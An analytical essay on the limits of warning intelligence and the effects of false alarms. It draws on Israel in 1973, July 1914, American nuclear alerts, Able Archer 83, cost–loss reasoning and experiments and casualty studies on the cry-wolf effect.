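Betts argues that good intelligence can't push the chance of an attack without notice close to zero, though the table makes this look possible. Evidence about an enemy's intentions is always ambiguous, reforms made after a failure weaken with time, and leaders often dismiss correct estimates. He thinks most major failures come from the psychology of the people in charge, and far fewer from analysts overlooking relevant facts.

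He also considers the usual remedies and finds that each is either impractical or creates a new problem. In October 1973 officials disregarded fresh reports because they contradicted finished analysis. A Senate committee found that a preference for the latest raw reports over careful analysis had contributed to an American failure in the Cyprus crisis of 1974. A rule of trusting raw reports would have helped in 1973 but done harm in 1974. Another remedy is worst-case analysis, but Grabo warns that an intelligence service that always presented the worst interpretation would lose all credibility.

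In *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, the historian Avi Shlaim proposed that Israel create an intelligence adviser to the prime minister and a central evaluation unit, and give civilian agencies more independence. Betts points out that the United States already had an equivalent of each, yet its analysts still failed to foresee the war. His argument is weakened by the Americans' heavy reliance on Israeli estimates. Independent analysts might have done better, but only if they had other sources.

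Grabo writes that in probably every warning failure somebody, more often than not a minority, was right and did not get a proper hearing. Historians rarely study the dissenters who predicted wars that never came, so this doesn't mean that leaders should usually follow the minority. Betts repeats a joke about a British official who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every year that war was coming, and said he was wrong only twice. His forecasts were right about 96% of the time but missed both world wars.

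Betts's argument is persuasive about intelligence in general, but it doesn't show that the surprise of 1973 was unavoidable, because some of the errors were quite specific. Zeira could have switched on the devices or told his superiors that they were off, and Elazar could have asked for the reserves on 5 October. Betts's argument does give governments a reason to limit the damage from a missed warning, such as by keeping more regular troops at the front or shortening the time that reserves need. The extra tanks on the Golan did this in a small way, and they would have cost little if no war had come.

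Elazar and Zeira both lost their posts because of the Agranat Commission's findings. Israeli analysts then had good reason to fear another miss more than another false alarm. When Sadat flew to Israel in 1977 to open peace talks, Military Intelligence still thought the visit might be part of a deception plan.

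## Allowing for alerts that provoke the other side

Unlike a volcano, an enemy may react to the precautions taken against it. In October 1973, some Israelis feared that a full call-up would lead to escalation. To account for this risk, the cost–loss rule needs another term for the chance that the alert itself causes a war.

C and L are the cost of acting and the loss averted, as before, and q is now the probability of an attack if nobody raises the alert. Let r be the amount by which the alert raises the probability of war, and W the cost of a war that finds the country prepared. The alert is worth its price only if

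qL > C + rW

Suppose an attack has a 2% chance, and an alert costing 5 units (C) would avert a loss of 1,000 (L). The alert averts 20 units on average, for a net gain of 15. If it also adds one percentage point (r) to the chance of a war that would bring a loss of 2,000 (W), the added risk brings an average loss of 20, turning the net gain into a net loss of 5. The chance of attack needed to justify the alert, (C + rW)/L, rises from 0.5% to 2.5%.

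An alert can also deter, because an attacker who was counting on surprise may give up once the defender is ready. In that case r is negative. With the same figures:

| Effect of the alert on the chance of war | Net gain from the alert |
|---|---|
| Lowers it by 0.5 percentage points | 25 |
| None | 15 |
| Raises it by 0.75 points | 0 |
| Raises it by 1 point | −5 |
| Raises it by 2 points | −25 |

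The decision depends on differences of about a percentage point, which no intelligence service can measure. Past alerts are little help, because an alert that deterred an attack counts as a false alarm, and one that provoked a war counts as a hit.

### July 1914

The outbreak of the First World War is the standard example of a provocative alert. Most European soldiers in 1914 were reservists, and mobilizing meant calling them up and moving them to the frontier by rail. Germany expected to fight France and Russia together. Its war plan, known as the Schlieffen Plan, sent nearly the whole army west to defeat France in about six weeks, before the slower Russians were ready. Each day by which Russia mobilized ahead of Germany used up part of that margin. The main steps were:

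- **23 July:** Austria-Hungary, with a German promise of support, sent Serbia an ultimatum over the murder of the heir to the Austrian throne.
- **25–26 July:** Russia, Serbia's protector, began secret preparations for war. The German ambassador was soon protesting about reports that Russian troops were moving west.
- **28 July:** Austria declared war on Serbia.
- **29 July:** Germany warned Russia that further measures would force it to mobilize too. The tsar approved a general mobilization, cancelled it that evening, and ordered a partial one against Austria alone.
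- **30 July:** The tsar gave in to his generals and his foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, and ordered general mobilization from the next day.
- **31 July:** Germany declared a state of imminent danger of war and gave Russia twelve hours to stop.
- **1 August:** Germany mobilized and declared war on Russia. Its troops entered Luxembourg the next day and Belgium on 4 August.

The Russian generals had argued that a partial mobilization would throw any later general one into confusion, so the tsar had no safe intermediate step. Once the tsar agreed to general mobilization, Sazonov told the chief of staff that he could now smash his telephone, so that the tsar could not call to reverse the order again. Russia's army could then have waited behind its border for weeks, but the German plan required troops to attack the Belgian fortress of Liège within days of mobilizing.

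Russia also hid its mobilization. According to *The First World War*, a history of the end of the Habsburg monarchy, Sazonov blamed the Austrians for mobilizing eight army corps but did not mention that Russia was mobilizing thirteen, along with two fleets. Russia officially told only its allies that general mobilization had begun. The German ambassador still learned enough to tell Berlin that Russia would not back down.

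The historian A. J. P. Taylor called the First World War a "war by timetable" because he thought military schedules had carried governments into a war they had not chosen. Marc Trachtenberg disagreed in "The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914", arguing that the leaders knew what mobilization would lead to when they ordered it. In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), a debate with other scholars, he argues that the Germans were largely reacting to Russian moves, and that Russian and French deception shows that both governments understood the risk. He also doubts that the rush to mobilize cut short a promising negotiation, because the continental powers had hardly discussed what a settlement might contain. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) also gives more weight than older accounts to Serbian and Russian conduct.

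Critics of this approach put the blame back on Germany. In the same debate, Dale Copeland argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a local one because it wanted to fight before Russia grew stronger. He thinks Russia and France mobilized only because they expected war within days, so the exact order of the mobilizations is a distraction. Stephen Schuker agrees that Germany's governing elite was the only one looking for an excuse to strike first. John Röhl, the Kaiser's biographer, points to a December 1912 meeting at which Wilhelm II and his military chiefs had already discussed an early war.

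Neither side in this argument thinks governments mobilized without knowing the danger. The historian Turner notes that the French and Russian general staffs knew the outline of the Schlieffen Plan, so they had good reason to expect a German attack in response. The scholars disagree mainly about how likely war was before Russia's order. If Copeland is right and the chance was already 90%, the order could have added at most 10 points, and Russia was sensible to prepare. If talks still had a good chance of succeeding and war was only 30% likely, the order could have added as much as 70 points.

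Beliefs about warfare made waiting look more dangerous than it was. Europeans increasingly thought that attackers had the advantage and that wars would be short, even though machine guns, barbed wire and railways were strengthening defence (Van Evera 1984). If the generals had understood this, Russia could have mobilized later at less risk, and Germany would have had less reason to treat a Russian mobilization as an emergency.

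### American nuclear alerts

Nuclear weapons make W, the cost of a war, so large that a tiny added risk of war can outweigh everything else. If the war in the first example cost a million units instead of 2,000, and nothing else changed, an added risk of about 1 in 67,000 would cancel the gain of 15.

American forces use a scale of readiness called DEFCON, which runs from 5 in peacetime to 1 for war. The political scientist Scott Sagan studied the alerts of 1960, 1962 and 1973 in *Nuclear Alerts and Crisis Management* (1985). In May 1960 a summit in Paris was breaking down after the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane. The defence secretary, who was in Paris, asked for a quiet increase in readiness, mostly in communications. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered DEFCON 3 worldwide, and the public soon knew about it.

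During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the command that controlled American bombers and land-based missiles went to DEFCON 2 and kept dozens of armed bombers in the air. Its commander sent an unencoded message about the alert so that the Soviets could hear it. The alert may have helped persuade the Soviet Union to withdraw its missiles from Cuba. But on 27 October an American U-2 on a routine mission lost its way and flew over Soviet territory. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, complained the next day that his forces could easily have taken it for a nuclear bomber.

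On the night of 24 October 1973, near the end of the war in the Middle East, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev warned that he might send troops to the region without the United States. The United States raised its military alert to DEFCON 3, hoping to keep the order secret from the public, but it was in the news by morning. The Soviet Union did not raise its own nuclear alert, and the next day it accepted a United Nations force without Soviet or American troops. It is unclear whether it had seriously planned to intervene, so the case is weak evidence that the alert deterred anything.

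None of these alerts led to war, but three cases are too few to show that the risk was negligible. If each had carried a 5% chance of war, there would still have been about an 86% chance that none led to war.

A fourth alert, which President Nixon ordered in October 1969, was purely a signal. *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, by Sagan and Suri, describes how he meant it to persuade Moscow and Hanoi that he would do whatever was necessary to end the Vietnam War. The war nevertheless went on for years. A reviewer in *The New York Review of Books* cites Richard Betts's view that leaders on both sides needed to learn thoroughly how alerts work, so that military signals would match their political aims. In 1960, for example, a request for quiet preparation became a worldwide alert.

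### False missile warnings

Nuclear forces on alert also depend on sensors and computers that sometimes falsely report attacks. On 9 November 1979 screens at American command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack. Somebody had run a training scenario on a computer connected to the live warning system. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard. Officers checked the raw data from satellites and radars, found no missiles and called off the alarm after about six minutes.

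On 3 June 1980 the screens again showed incoming missiles, in numbers that kept changing, and bomber crews started their engines. The sensors had again detected nothing, and the changing numbers did not fit a real attack. A faulty chip was putting the digit 2 into messages that should have reported zero missiles. The fault recurred three days later.

On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that the system had shown only five missiles, far fewer than he expected in a real first strike, and that he did not fully trust it. Sunlight reflected from high clouds probably caused the alarm. Ground radars could not have confirmed or ruled out an attack until later, so Petrov had to judge with much less help than the Americans had in 1979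 and 1980.

The historian Simon Miles stresses in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that the General Staff in Moscow accepted Petrov's conclusion at once. He infers that Soviet commanders did not seriously expect a surprise attack, since officers who feared one would have questioned such a quick dismissal of the alarm. The inference is fair for September, but it also means that the outcome depended on how likely an attack seemed beforehand.

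Suppose a system always detects a real attack and raises a false alarm on one night in a thousand. If an officer puts the chance of an attack that night at one in a million, an alarm should raise that estimate to about one in a thousand. If a crisis has already raised the starting estimate to 1%, the same alarm should raise it to 91%. These figures are invented, but they show a second way an alert can lead to war, by making the other side's next false alarm more believable.

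Sagan has written of a "catch 22 of close calls", a phrase the Hudson Institute repeats in a discussion of inadvertent war. A false alarm that somebody catches can be evidence that the safeguards work or that dangerous errors keep happening. Catching three false alarms in a row is too little evidence to tell which, because safeguards that failed one time in three would still do so about 30% of the time.

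### Able Archer 83

Six weeks after Petrov's false alarm, NATO held an annual exercise called Able Archer. Headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons by exchanging messages, and hardly any troops moved. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) describes that year's fictional scenario, in which war begins in Yemen, spreads to Syria and Iran, and reaches Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway. Soviet troops then invade West Germany using chemical weapons, and NATO eventually responds with nuclear strikes.

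Relations were already very bad. The Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing all 269 people aboard, the United States had invaded Grenada in October, and new American missiles were about to arrive in Western Europe. The exercise had also changed. According to a British report quoted in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1981–1988, Volume IV*, NATO used new message formats and simulated a climb from normal readiness to general alert. In earlier years the exercise had begun at general alert.

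Soviet intelligence was meanwhile building a system to detect preparations for a nuclear attack, called RYaN after the Russian abbreviation for "nuclear missile attack". Its planned indicators included full car parks at government offices, blood drives, the evacuation of museums and the mass slaughter of livestock. In February 1983 the KGB sent its offices abroad a list of signs to look for. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, said these offices had to report alarming information even when they did not believe it. This rule set the reporting threshold close to zero, so Moscow would receive many false signs whatever NATO did.

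In February 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which advises the White House, completed a secret study of the Soviet reaction. It listed these measures among others:

- Parts of at least two air armies stationed near the front went on alert several days before the exercise began, which by the board's dates was on 7 November. Some aircraft were to be ready within 30 minutes.
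- Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them.
- From 4 to 10 November the air force stopped all flights except intelligence missions, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible available.
- The Soviets flew more than 36 intelligence missions, far more than during earlier Able Archers.

Leonard Perroots, then head of intelligence for the American air force in Europe, learned of part of this on 5 November. In *End of Tour Report Addendum*, a memo he wrote as he retired, Perroots (1989) recalls a report that fighter-bombers in East Germany had gone on alert, at least 108 of them if the order applied equally to every regiment. His commander asked whether to raise the readiness of real American forces. Perroots said that the evidence was insufficient and that they should watch and wait.

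A report in December added that a Soviet air army, which Miles's critics place in Poland, had made "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Perroots writes that he is not sure what he would have advised had he known this at the time. Gordievsky later reported that Moscow's analysts expected a Western attack to begin from a stage of NATO alert called State Orange. American forces were simulating State Orange when Perroots gave his advice, so a real alert would have matched the sign the analysts were looking for.

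Under the simple cost–loss rule, the case for an American alert was quite strong. With the figures from the first example, a 1% chance of a Soviet attack would have justified an alert, for a gain of 5. That gain would have disappeared if the alert had raised the risk of war by a quarter of a percentage point. The advisory board called the decision not to respond "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because nobody had told Perroots or his commander how nervous the Soviets might be.

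### How close was it to war?

The board concluded that the Americans might inadvertently have put their relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". It thought some Soviet forces were preparing to pre-empt or counter a NATO attack launched under cover of the exercise, but admitted that the depth of Soviet concern was hard to gauge. American intelligence had found no sign of the large mobilization that would normally come before a Soviet offensive. In a May 1984 estimate, analysts had judged that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war.

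Miles reexamines that earlier conclusion using archives in former Soviet-bloc countries and interviews with Soviet officials. He finds that RYaN was still a research project in 1983 and that officials did not settle its final list of 292 indicators until 1986. East German officers knew the scenario in advance and described it as an exercise. Soviet monitors believed they would recognize a real order to release nuclear weapons. The Politburo, the ruling committee of the Soviet Communist Party, dealt mainly with domestic matters at its first two meetings after the exercise. Most accounts of a near-war originate with Gordievsky, and none of the documents he smuggled out links RYaN directly to Able Archer.

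This is strong evidence that Soviet leaders were not about to launch a nuclear strike, but weaker evidence about the armed forces. The most important Soviet records remain closed, and retired generals may not want to admit having panicked. The evidence for the air alert does not depend on Gordievsky, who, according to Perroots, knew nothing about it. Miles interprets the alert partly as a message to Washington that Soviet forces were ready. But the board found that the Soviets ordered many of the steps in secret to avoid detection, which is hard to reconcile with sending a message.

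Miles's best argument from timing is that the alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to simulated nuclear use. He reasons that people who feared a disguised attack would not have relaxed then. But if Moscow expected the attack to come from State Orange, the period of greatest danger may already have passed. The dates are also in dispute. The board found that the alert had ended by 11 November, and Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017), a letter from a researcher who considers the danger real, cites an air force report to dispute the claim that the exercise ran from 2 to 11 November. Another often-cited detail, that American aircraft taxied out with realistic dummy warheads, has no firm date either. A reply published by Unredacted objects that the board relied on what somebody had told it and that such drills took place throughout the year.

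Newer documents support a middle position. In 2018 the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, published testimony from Viktor Yesin, a Soviet missile officer, that his forces had gone on "combat alert" and that the chief of the General Staff was monitoring the exercise. He also said he never came close to launching. Miles quotes him as saying that commanders knew NATO was only holding an exercise. Both statements can be true, since an officer may think an attack unlikely and still prepare for one, as Elazar did in Israel.

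The State Department made Perroots's memo public in February 2021, in a volume of its document collection. The department has since removed 15 pages on Able Archer from that volume, according to the National Security Archive (2025), which republished them. They include a reply to Perroots by CIA officials, who called the episode "worrisome" and wanted Washington to give commanders faster and more accurate warning. Without it, they wrote, another officer in his position might recommend a precautionary alert with "serious escalatory consequences". The officials were probably right, but faster warning alone could have made matters worse. If Perroots had received the December report in early November, he would have known that the Soviets were preparing nuclear weapons, but not that they might be doing so out of fear.

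### What makes an alert dangerous

An alert provokes the other side by raising its estimate of the chance of an attack. Suppose that Soviet commanders put the chance of a NATO attack in some week at 1%, and that they see activity 20 times as common before an attack as in an ordinary week. Their estimate should rise to about 17%. If NATO does the same thing every November, the activity is weak evidence of an attack, and their estimate should barely move. The new procedures of 1983 made the activity less routine and therefore less reassuring.

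The danger is therefore greatest when an alert resembles preparation for an attack. Sending reservists to dig trenches far behind a border looks defensive, but loading nuclear weapons onto aircraft could be a step towards either attack or retaliation. The Soviet defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, complained that NATO exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from real deployments for aggression. Soviet war planners assumed that NATO would attack under cover of a large exercise, as the Soviet Union itself had done when it invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968.

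An alert can deter an enemy only if the enemy notices it, but noticing it may frighten the enemy into acting first. Hiding the preparations is also risky, because the enemy may discover part of them and wonder why they were secret. Russia's preparations looked that way to Germany in July 1914. The Americans saw only part of the Soviet air alert in 1983, and Perroots's restraint mattered because he could not tell what the rest would look like.

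An alert that is hard to reverse gives the other side less time to find out what it means. Russia's general mobilization in 1914 took days and could not easily stop halfway, and each day Germany waited made its war plan less likely to work. The Soviet air alert of 1983 ended within about a week, and NATO had no plan that would fail if it waited. Having several levels of readiness helps a military little if stepping down from one would leave it exposed.

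American officials kept President Reagan and other senior figures out of Able Archer 83 to make clear that it was only a rehearsal. Perroots afterwards proposed moving the exercise away from 7 November, a Soviet holiday when a pause in flying would seem normal and could hide an alert. Governments can also make it safer to wait before acting on a warning. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) recommends that the United States take its land-based missiles off high alert. It also recommends removing the options for rapid launch from the war plans, so that the missiles would not return to alert in a crisis, which would look like preparation for an attack. Submarines at sea would still deter an attack, and because an enemy can't easily destroy them, their commanders have no need to fire on a warning alone.

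## Testing in experiments whether false alarms weaken responses

A false alarm can also do damage at home if the people it was meant to protect stop responding. The Israeli case of 1973 could not show how far this happened, because the spring alert was only one of several reasons to wait in October. In an experiment, a researcher can randomly assign people to get many or few false alarms. If those who get many then respond less to warnings, the false alarms are the likely cause. The usual measure is *compliance*, the share of people who take the advised action when warned.

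### Cancelled threats

Later work builds on experiments that the Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described in his book *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told people to expect a painful electric shock and then cancelled it. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, each false alarm made the warnings less credible.

Threatening people with a shock produces real fear that an experimenter can measure. In an earlier study by Hess and Breznitz, *Termination of a stressful task reduces fear of an approaching shock*, 96 people waited six minutes for a shock they could not avoid. Half of them also did a stressful task that ended 30 seconds before the shock was due, and their heart rates showed less fear than the others'. But people waiting for an unavoidable shock have nothing to decide. If they fear a second threat less than the first, they may believe it less, but that doesn't show they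 would refuse to leave a threatened town. Breznitz's later experiments therefore gave people ways to protect themselves, along with other tasks to do at the same time.

The UCL Warning Research Centre's briefing *False alarms and near misses* (2023), which cites Breznitz, advises agencies to be open with the public because transparency can reduce scepticism and increase trust. Later experimenters tried several kinds of openness, such as stating the probability of the event, explaining how they worked out the advice, and telling people afterwards whether their decisions had been right.

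### Salting the roads

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, gave people a decision to make. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, his doctoral dissertation, reports the experiment in more detail. The analysis covers 354 psychology students, who played managers of a road maintenance company on 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them unsalted on a night that froze cost $5,000, so the cost–loss ratio was 20%. Most of the students got advice from a computer aid, which recommended salting whenever the probability of freezing reached a set threshold. The researchers varied that threshold between groups:

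| Threshold for advising salt | Times the aid advised salt | False alarms | False-alarm ratio | Freezing nights missed, of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 68% | 0 |
| 20% (the cost–loss rule) | 45 | 29 | 64% | 2 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 6 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 53% | 11 |

The number of false alarms falls by almost four-fifths from the first row to the last, but the false-alarm ratio falls by only 15 percentage points, because a stricter aid also gives fewer correct warnings.

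The press and the paper's own abstract give different impressions of the result. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) quotes the researchers as finding a "significant cry wolf effect" of moderate size. The abstract stresses that lowering the false-alarm ratio slightly made no significant difference. Both are correct, because they are about different groups. An *effect size* is the difference between two groups' averages, in standard deviations, and psychologists usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. LeClerc's averages and standard deviations give these effect sizes:

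| Change | Compliance | Quality of decisions | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm ratio cut from 68% to 64% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| False-alarm ratio cut from 64% to 60% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability of freezing added to the advice, at 64% | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The moderate effect comes from the group whose aid had a 10% threshold. This aid recommended salting on 11 more nights than the 20% aid did, all with a 10% to 20% chance of freezing, and only two of those nights froze. Salting on such nights costs more than it saves on average, so students who refused were right. The effect on compliance was also larger among students who saw the probabilities (about 0.7), and so could tell that the advice was poor, than among those who saw only the advice (about 0.3). Part of the apparent cry-wolf effect was therefore probably students sensibly rejecting bad advice.

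The failure to find an effect between 64% and 60% is not strong evidence either, because LeClerc's direct test of that change used only 73 students. If the true effect had been 0.3, a test of that size would have given a significant result only about one time in four.

At the strictest threshold, compliance fell again, probably because the aid missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. Students given this threshold had the highest average trust in the forecasts, but the advice had no influence on them. Reported trust in a warning is therefore a poor guide to whether people will follow it.

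The aid was of little use to students who saw only its advice. Following the 20% aid every night would have cost an average of $920 a night, but these students' choices cost about $1,050, not much less than the $1,084 for students with no aid. In an earlier version of the experiment, 25 of the aid's 42 recommendations to salt were false alarms, and students followed the aid for an average of three nights before abandoning it.

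### Recommendations and probabilities

The largest effect in the road-salting experiment came from adding a probability. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, compared the two kinds of message directly. They divided 240 students among eight treatments, and each student played 100 rounds of a cost–loss game. In every round, the student could pay for protection or risk losing 100 tokens. Protection cost 75 tokens in half of the treatments and 25 in the other half. The probability of a loss changed from round to round and averaged 50%.

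A student who knows only the average should take the risk when protection costs 75 and pay when it costs 25. Bolton and Katok call this the status quo action, and it is the sensible default when there is no forecast. A forecast is useful mainly when it shows that the default is wrong this time. Some students saw the probability for each round, some saw a recommendation based on it, some saw both and some saw neither. They chose the better action in these shares of the rounds:

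| Information | Cost 75: kept to the default (risk) | Cost 75: left it (paid) | Cost 25: kept to the default (paid) | Cost 25: left it (risk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 77% | 22% | 70% | 28% |
| Probability | 81% | 88% | 78% | 94% |
| Recommendation | 86% | 62% | 87% | 68% |
| Both | 83% | 82% | 83% | 91% |

Recommendations worked better for keeping people on the default, and probabilities worked much better for getting them to leave it. Giving people both captured most of the benefit of each.

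The treatments with a cost of 75 are closer to a disaster warning, because people normally do nothing and a warning is a recommendation to pay for protection. If the probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, as Bolton and Katok's benchmark implies, a recommendation to pay was right about seven times in eight. Students still followed it only 62% of the time.

Bolton and Katok attribute much of this gap to a cry-wolf effect. They estimate that each earlier wrong forecast cut the odds that a student would leave the default by about 7% among students who saw probabilities and about 10% among those who saw only recommendations. The difference makes sense, because a forecast of 80% allows for the event not happening, while a plain instruction to pay does not. Practice made students more likely to leave the default. Over 100 rounds with about 31 wrong forecasts, this roughly offset the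 effect of the errors among students who saw probabilities, but not among those who saw only recommendations.

Bolton and Katok use "false alarm" for any forecast that turned out wrong, including advice to take the risk in a round that brought a loss, which is a miss in this report's terms. When protection cost 75, about nine in ten of the errors would have been misses, so it was mostly missed losses that made students less willing to pay for protection. When protection cost 25, most of the errors were real false alarms, but they made students less willing to stop protecting themselves. The experiment is good evidence that errors of any kind push people back towards what they would have done without a forecast, but much weaker evidence that false alarms make people ignore warnings of danger.

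A second study with 118 students tested whether an explanation of the advice could replace the probability. Some students learned that the advice came from comparing the cost with the average loss. The explanation reduced the cry-wolf effect a little but didn't significantly increase the share of good decisions, and it had less effect than showing the probability.

Probabilities can also discourage people from acting when they should. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, salting was worthwhile once the chance of freezing reached about 17%. When the chance was between 17% and 23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than those who saw only a temperature forecast. This is a serious problem for disaster warnings, since the cost–loss rule often calls for action at probabilities of a few per cent. LeClerc suggests telling people how much more likely than usual the event is, but notes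 that in medicine such figures can make people too cautious.

### How long the effect lasts

Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2024), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, studied a larger and more varied sample of 2,000 British residents recruited online. Each participant went through ten seasons, starting each one with 500 points, which an extreme season would wipe out. Participants saw the forecast probability of an extreme season, with a warning if it was 60% or more, and stated the most they would pay for protection. At the end, they received £1 per 100 points for one season chosen at random.

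For the first nine seasons, one group got accurate forecasts, one got forecasts that often overstated the risk, and one got forecasts that often understated it. In the tenth season all three groups got accurate forecasts, so any difference came from their earlier experience:

| Forecasts in seasons 1–9 | False-alarm ratio | Average payment in season 10 after a warning | Average payment in season 10 without one |
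|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 25% | 330 | 170 |
| Many false alarms | 58% | 305 | 170 |
| Many misses | 81% | 349 | 202 |

After many false alarms, people offered 25 points less when warned, a clear but small cry-wolf effect (effect size 0.2). Their experience would have justified a much larger drop. An extreme season followed only 42% of the warnings in the group with many false alarms, compared with 75% in the accurate group. A risk-neutral person who ignored the stated probabilities and judged only by past warnings would have offered about 210 points in the first group and 370 in the second.

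The false-alarm ratio alone predicted people's responses poorly. It was highest in the group with many misses, which received a warning in only about one season in six, and most of those warnings were false. Yet this group offered the most after a warning. They seem to have learned from unannounced extreme seasons that the forecasts understated the danger.

False alarms in the first three seasons lowered spending in the tenth about as much as recent ones did, whereas recent misses affected spending more than early ones. LeClerc found that students who first saw a run of poor forecasts did not regain their trust when the forecasts improved. But ten simulated seasons take only about ten minutes, so neither result shows that distrust would last for years.

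People in all three groups, even those who had received many false alarms, offered to spend more when a warning stated a higher probability. The stated probability had a much stronger influence than the history of errors, with an effect size of about 1.1.

### Operators of alarm systems

Pilots, nurses and factory operators may hear dozens of alarms in a shift because designers usually set the thresholds low, as they do for smoke detectors. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) explain in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* that operators who have had many false alarms tend to respond more slowly and less often.

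In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) had 138 students work on other tasks while alarms sounded, with 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms being true. About 90% of the students responded to alarms at roughly the rate at which they were true, so if a quarter were true, they responded to about a quarter. The other 10% or so responded to nearly all of the alarms or nearly none. More urgent alarms and easier tasks changed the response rates modestly.

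This decline is much steeper than in the road-salting experiment, and responding this way is usually a bad strategy. If a quarter of the alarms are true and ignoring a true one is ten times as bad as checking a false one, the operator should check every alarm. An operator who checks only a quarter of them, without being able to tell which are true, will on average ignore three-quarters of the real emergencies.

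Operators may also misjudge how good an alarm is compared with their own judgment. Wiczorek and Meyer asked 80 students to sort faulty products from good ones by the length of bars on a screen. Half of the students had an aid with a d′ of 2.6, much better than the 1.65 people had achieved alone in a pretest. These students trusted the aid about as much as they trusted themselves, and they followed it too little. Telling them after each decision whether they had been right increased both their trust in the aid and their performance. The other half had an aid with a d′ of about 1, which was worse than their own judgment, but they relied on it even when they received feedback.

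Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, tested warning beeps on licensed drivers watching real dashcam videos. In the first experiment, every video contained a hazard, and the beep was sometimes missing but never false. Drivers located the hazard faster with the beep, by about 0.4 seconds when it came half a second early. In the second experiment, half of the videos contained no hazard, and the beep was right 80% of the time for one group and 50% for the other. The beep did not help either group detect hazards, and the data were more than ten times as likely if it had no effect as if it had one.

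Ignoring the beep was the right choice for the 50% group, because it sounded equally often with and without a hazard. In the 80% group, the beep had a d′ of about 1.7 and was wrong one time in five, so it could add little for drivers who were already right about 93% of the time without much help. Song and Wolfe also changed two things at once, adding both false alarms and videos without a hazard. In the first experiment, drivers knew a hazard was coming, so the beep may only have prompted them to answer sooner.

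Drivers in several earlier simulator studies kept responding to imperfect collision warnings. Song and Wolfe point out that those drivers experienced eight or fewer false alarms, while drivers in their own study experienced at least 20. That could explain why the results differed, but nobody has shown it by varying only the number of false alarms.

### What the laboratory leaves out

Random assignment lets these researchers identify causes. They can also vary the number of false alarms separately from the wording of a message, which no weather service could do with real storms. But in most of the experiments the participants were students playing for a few dollars, and they received more warnings in an hour than most towns receive in decades. They had little to lose by ignoring a warning, so the experiments may exaggerate how readily people ignore warnings when their lives are at stake.

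Fear caused by a false alarm could make people more or less likely to respond to the next warning. In July 2020 a siren in Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people in Washington State, announced by mistake that the dam upstream had failed. Residents tried to flee and got stuck in traffic. Nautilus reports seven more false alarms over the next four years. One resident now leaves town every Wednesday to avoid the routine siren test, but says she would wait to find out whether the alarm was real if the siren sounded unexpectedly. The mayor says nobody joins him when he drives to the evacuation site after an alarm.

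In January 2018, people across Hawaii received a false phone alert about an incoming ballistic missile, and the correction came 38 minutes later. In a survey, at least one person said he could never trust the state's emergency agency again, while others said they would be better prepared next time. Respondents also reported conferring with neighbours and searching online before deciding what to do. Someone alone at a computer in a laboratory can't do this, but in a town a few sceptics could persuade a whole street to stay at home, or a few families loading their cars could persuade it to leave.

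Some experiments take place in daily life. In *Check or reject?*, von der Linde, Göcke and colleagues (2025) had people use a fire-warning app for two weeks to study how trust in it develops. Two weeks is still very short compared with the years that can pass between tornadoes or floods in one place. To study those intervals, researchers have to use surveys and casualty records, which lack random assignment.

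## Checking real warning records for a cry-wolf effect

Tornado warnings are the main real-world test of the cry-wolf effect. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019, *Cry Wolf Effect?*), and the ratio varies by county, so researchers can compare places that have had many false alarms with places that have had fewer. These places also differ in their housing, their storms and much else, which weakens the comparison.

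### Tornado casualties

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) ran a regression on deaths and injuries from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, controlling for each tornado's strength, how often tornadoes struck the area and how much notice the warning gave. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where the local false-alarm ratio was higher. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. The effect appeared whichever area and period they used to calculate the ratio.

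Casualty records don't depend on anyone's memory, but they don't show whether people took shelter. If false alarms caused the extra deaths, they presumably did so by making people less likely to shelter, and the drop would have to be large. Suppose sheltering removes 80% of the risk of dying and half of residents normally shelter. The share who shelter would then have to fall from 50% to 41% for deaths to rise by 12%, and to 28% for deaths to rise by 29%.

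Places with many false alarms may also be deadlier for other reasons. The American Southeast has frequent, weak and short-lived tornadoes, which forecasters fear will lead to too many false alarms. It also has many mobile homes, which partly explains why most American tornado deaths occur there. A regression can control for such differences only as far as its variables capture them.

### What residents did after a warning

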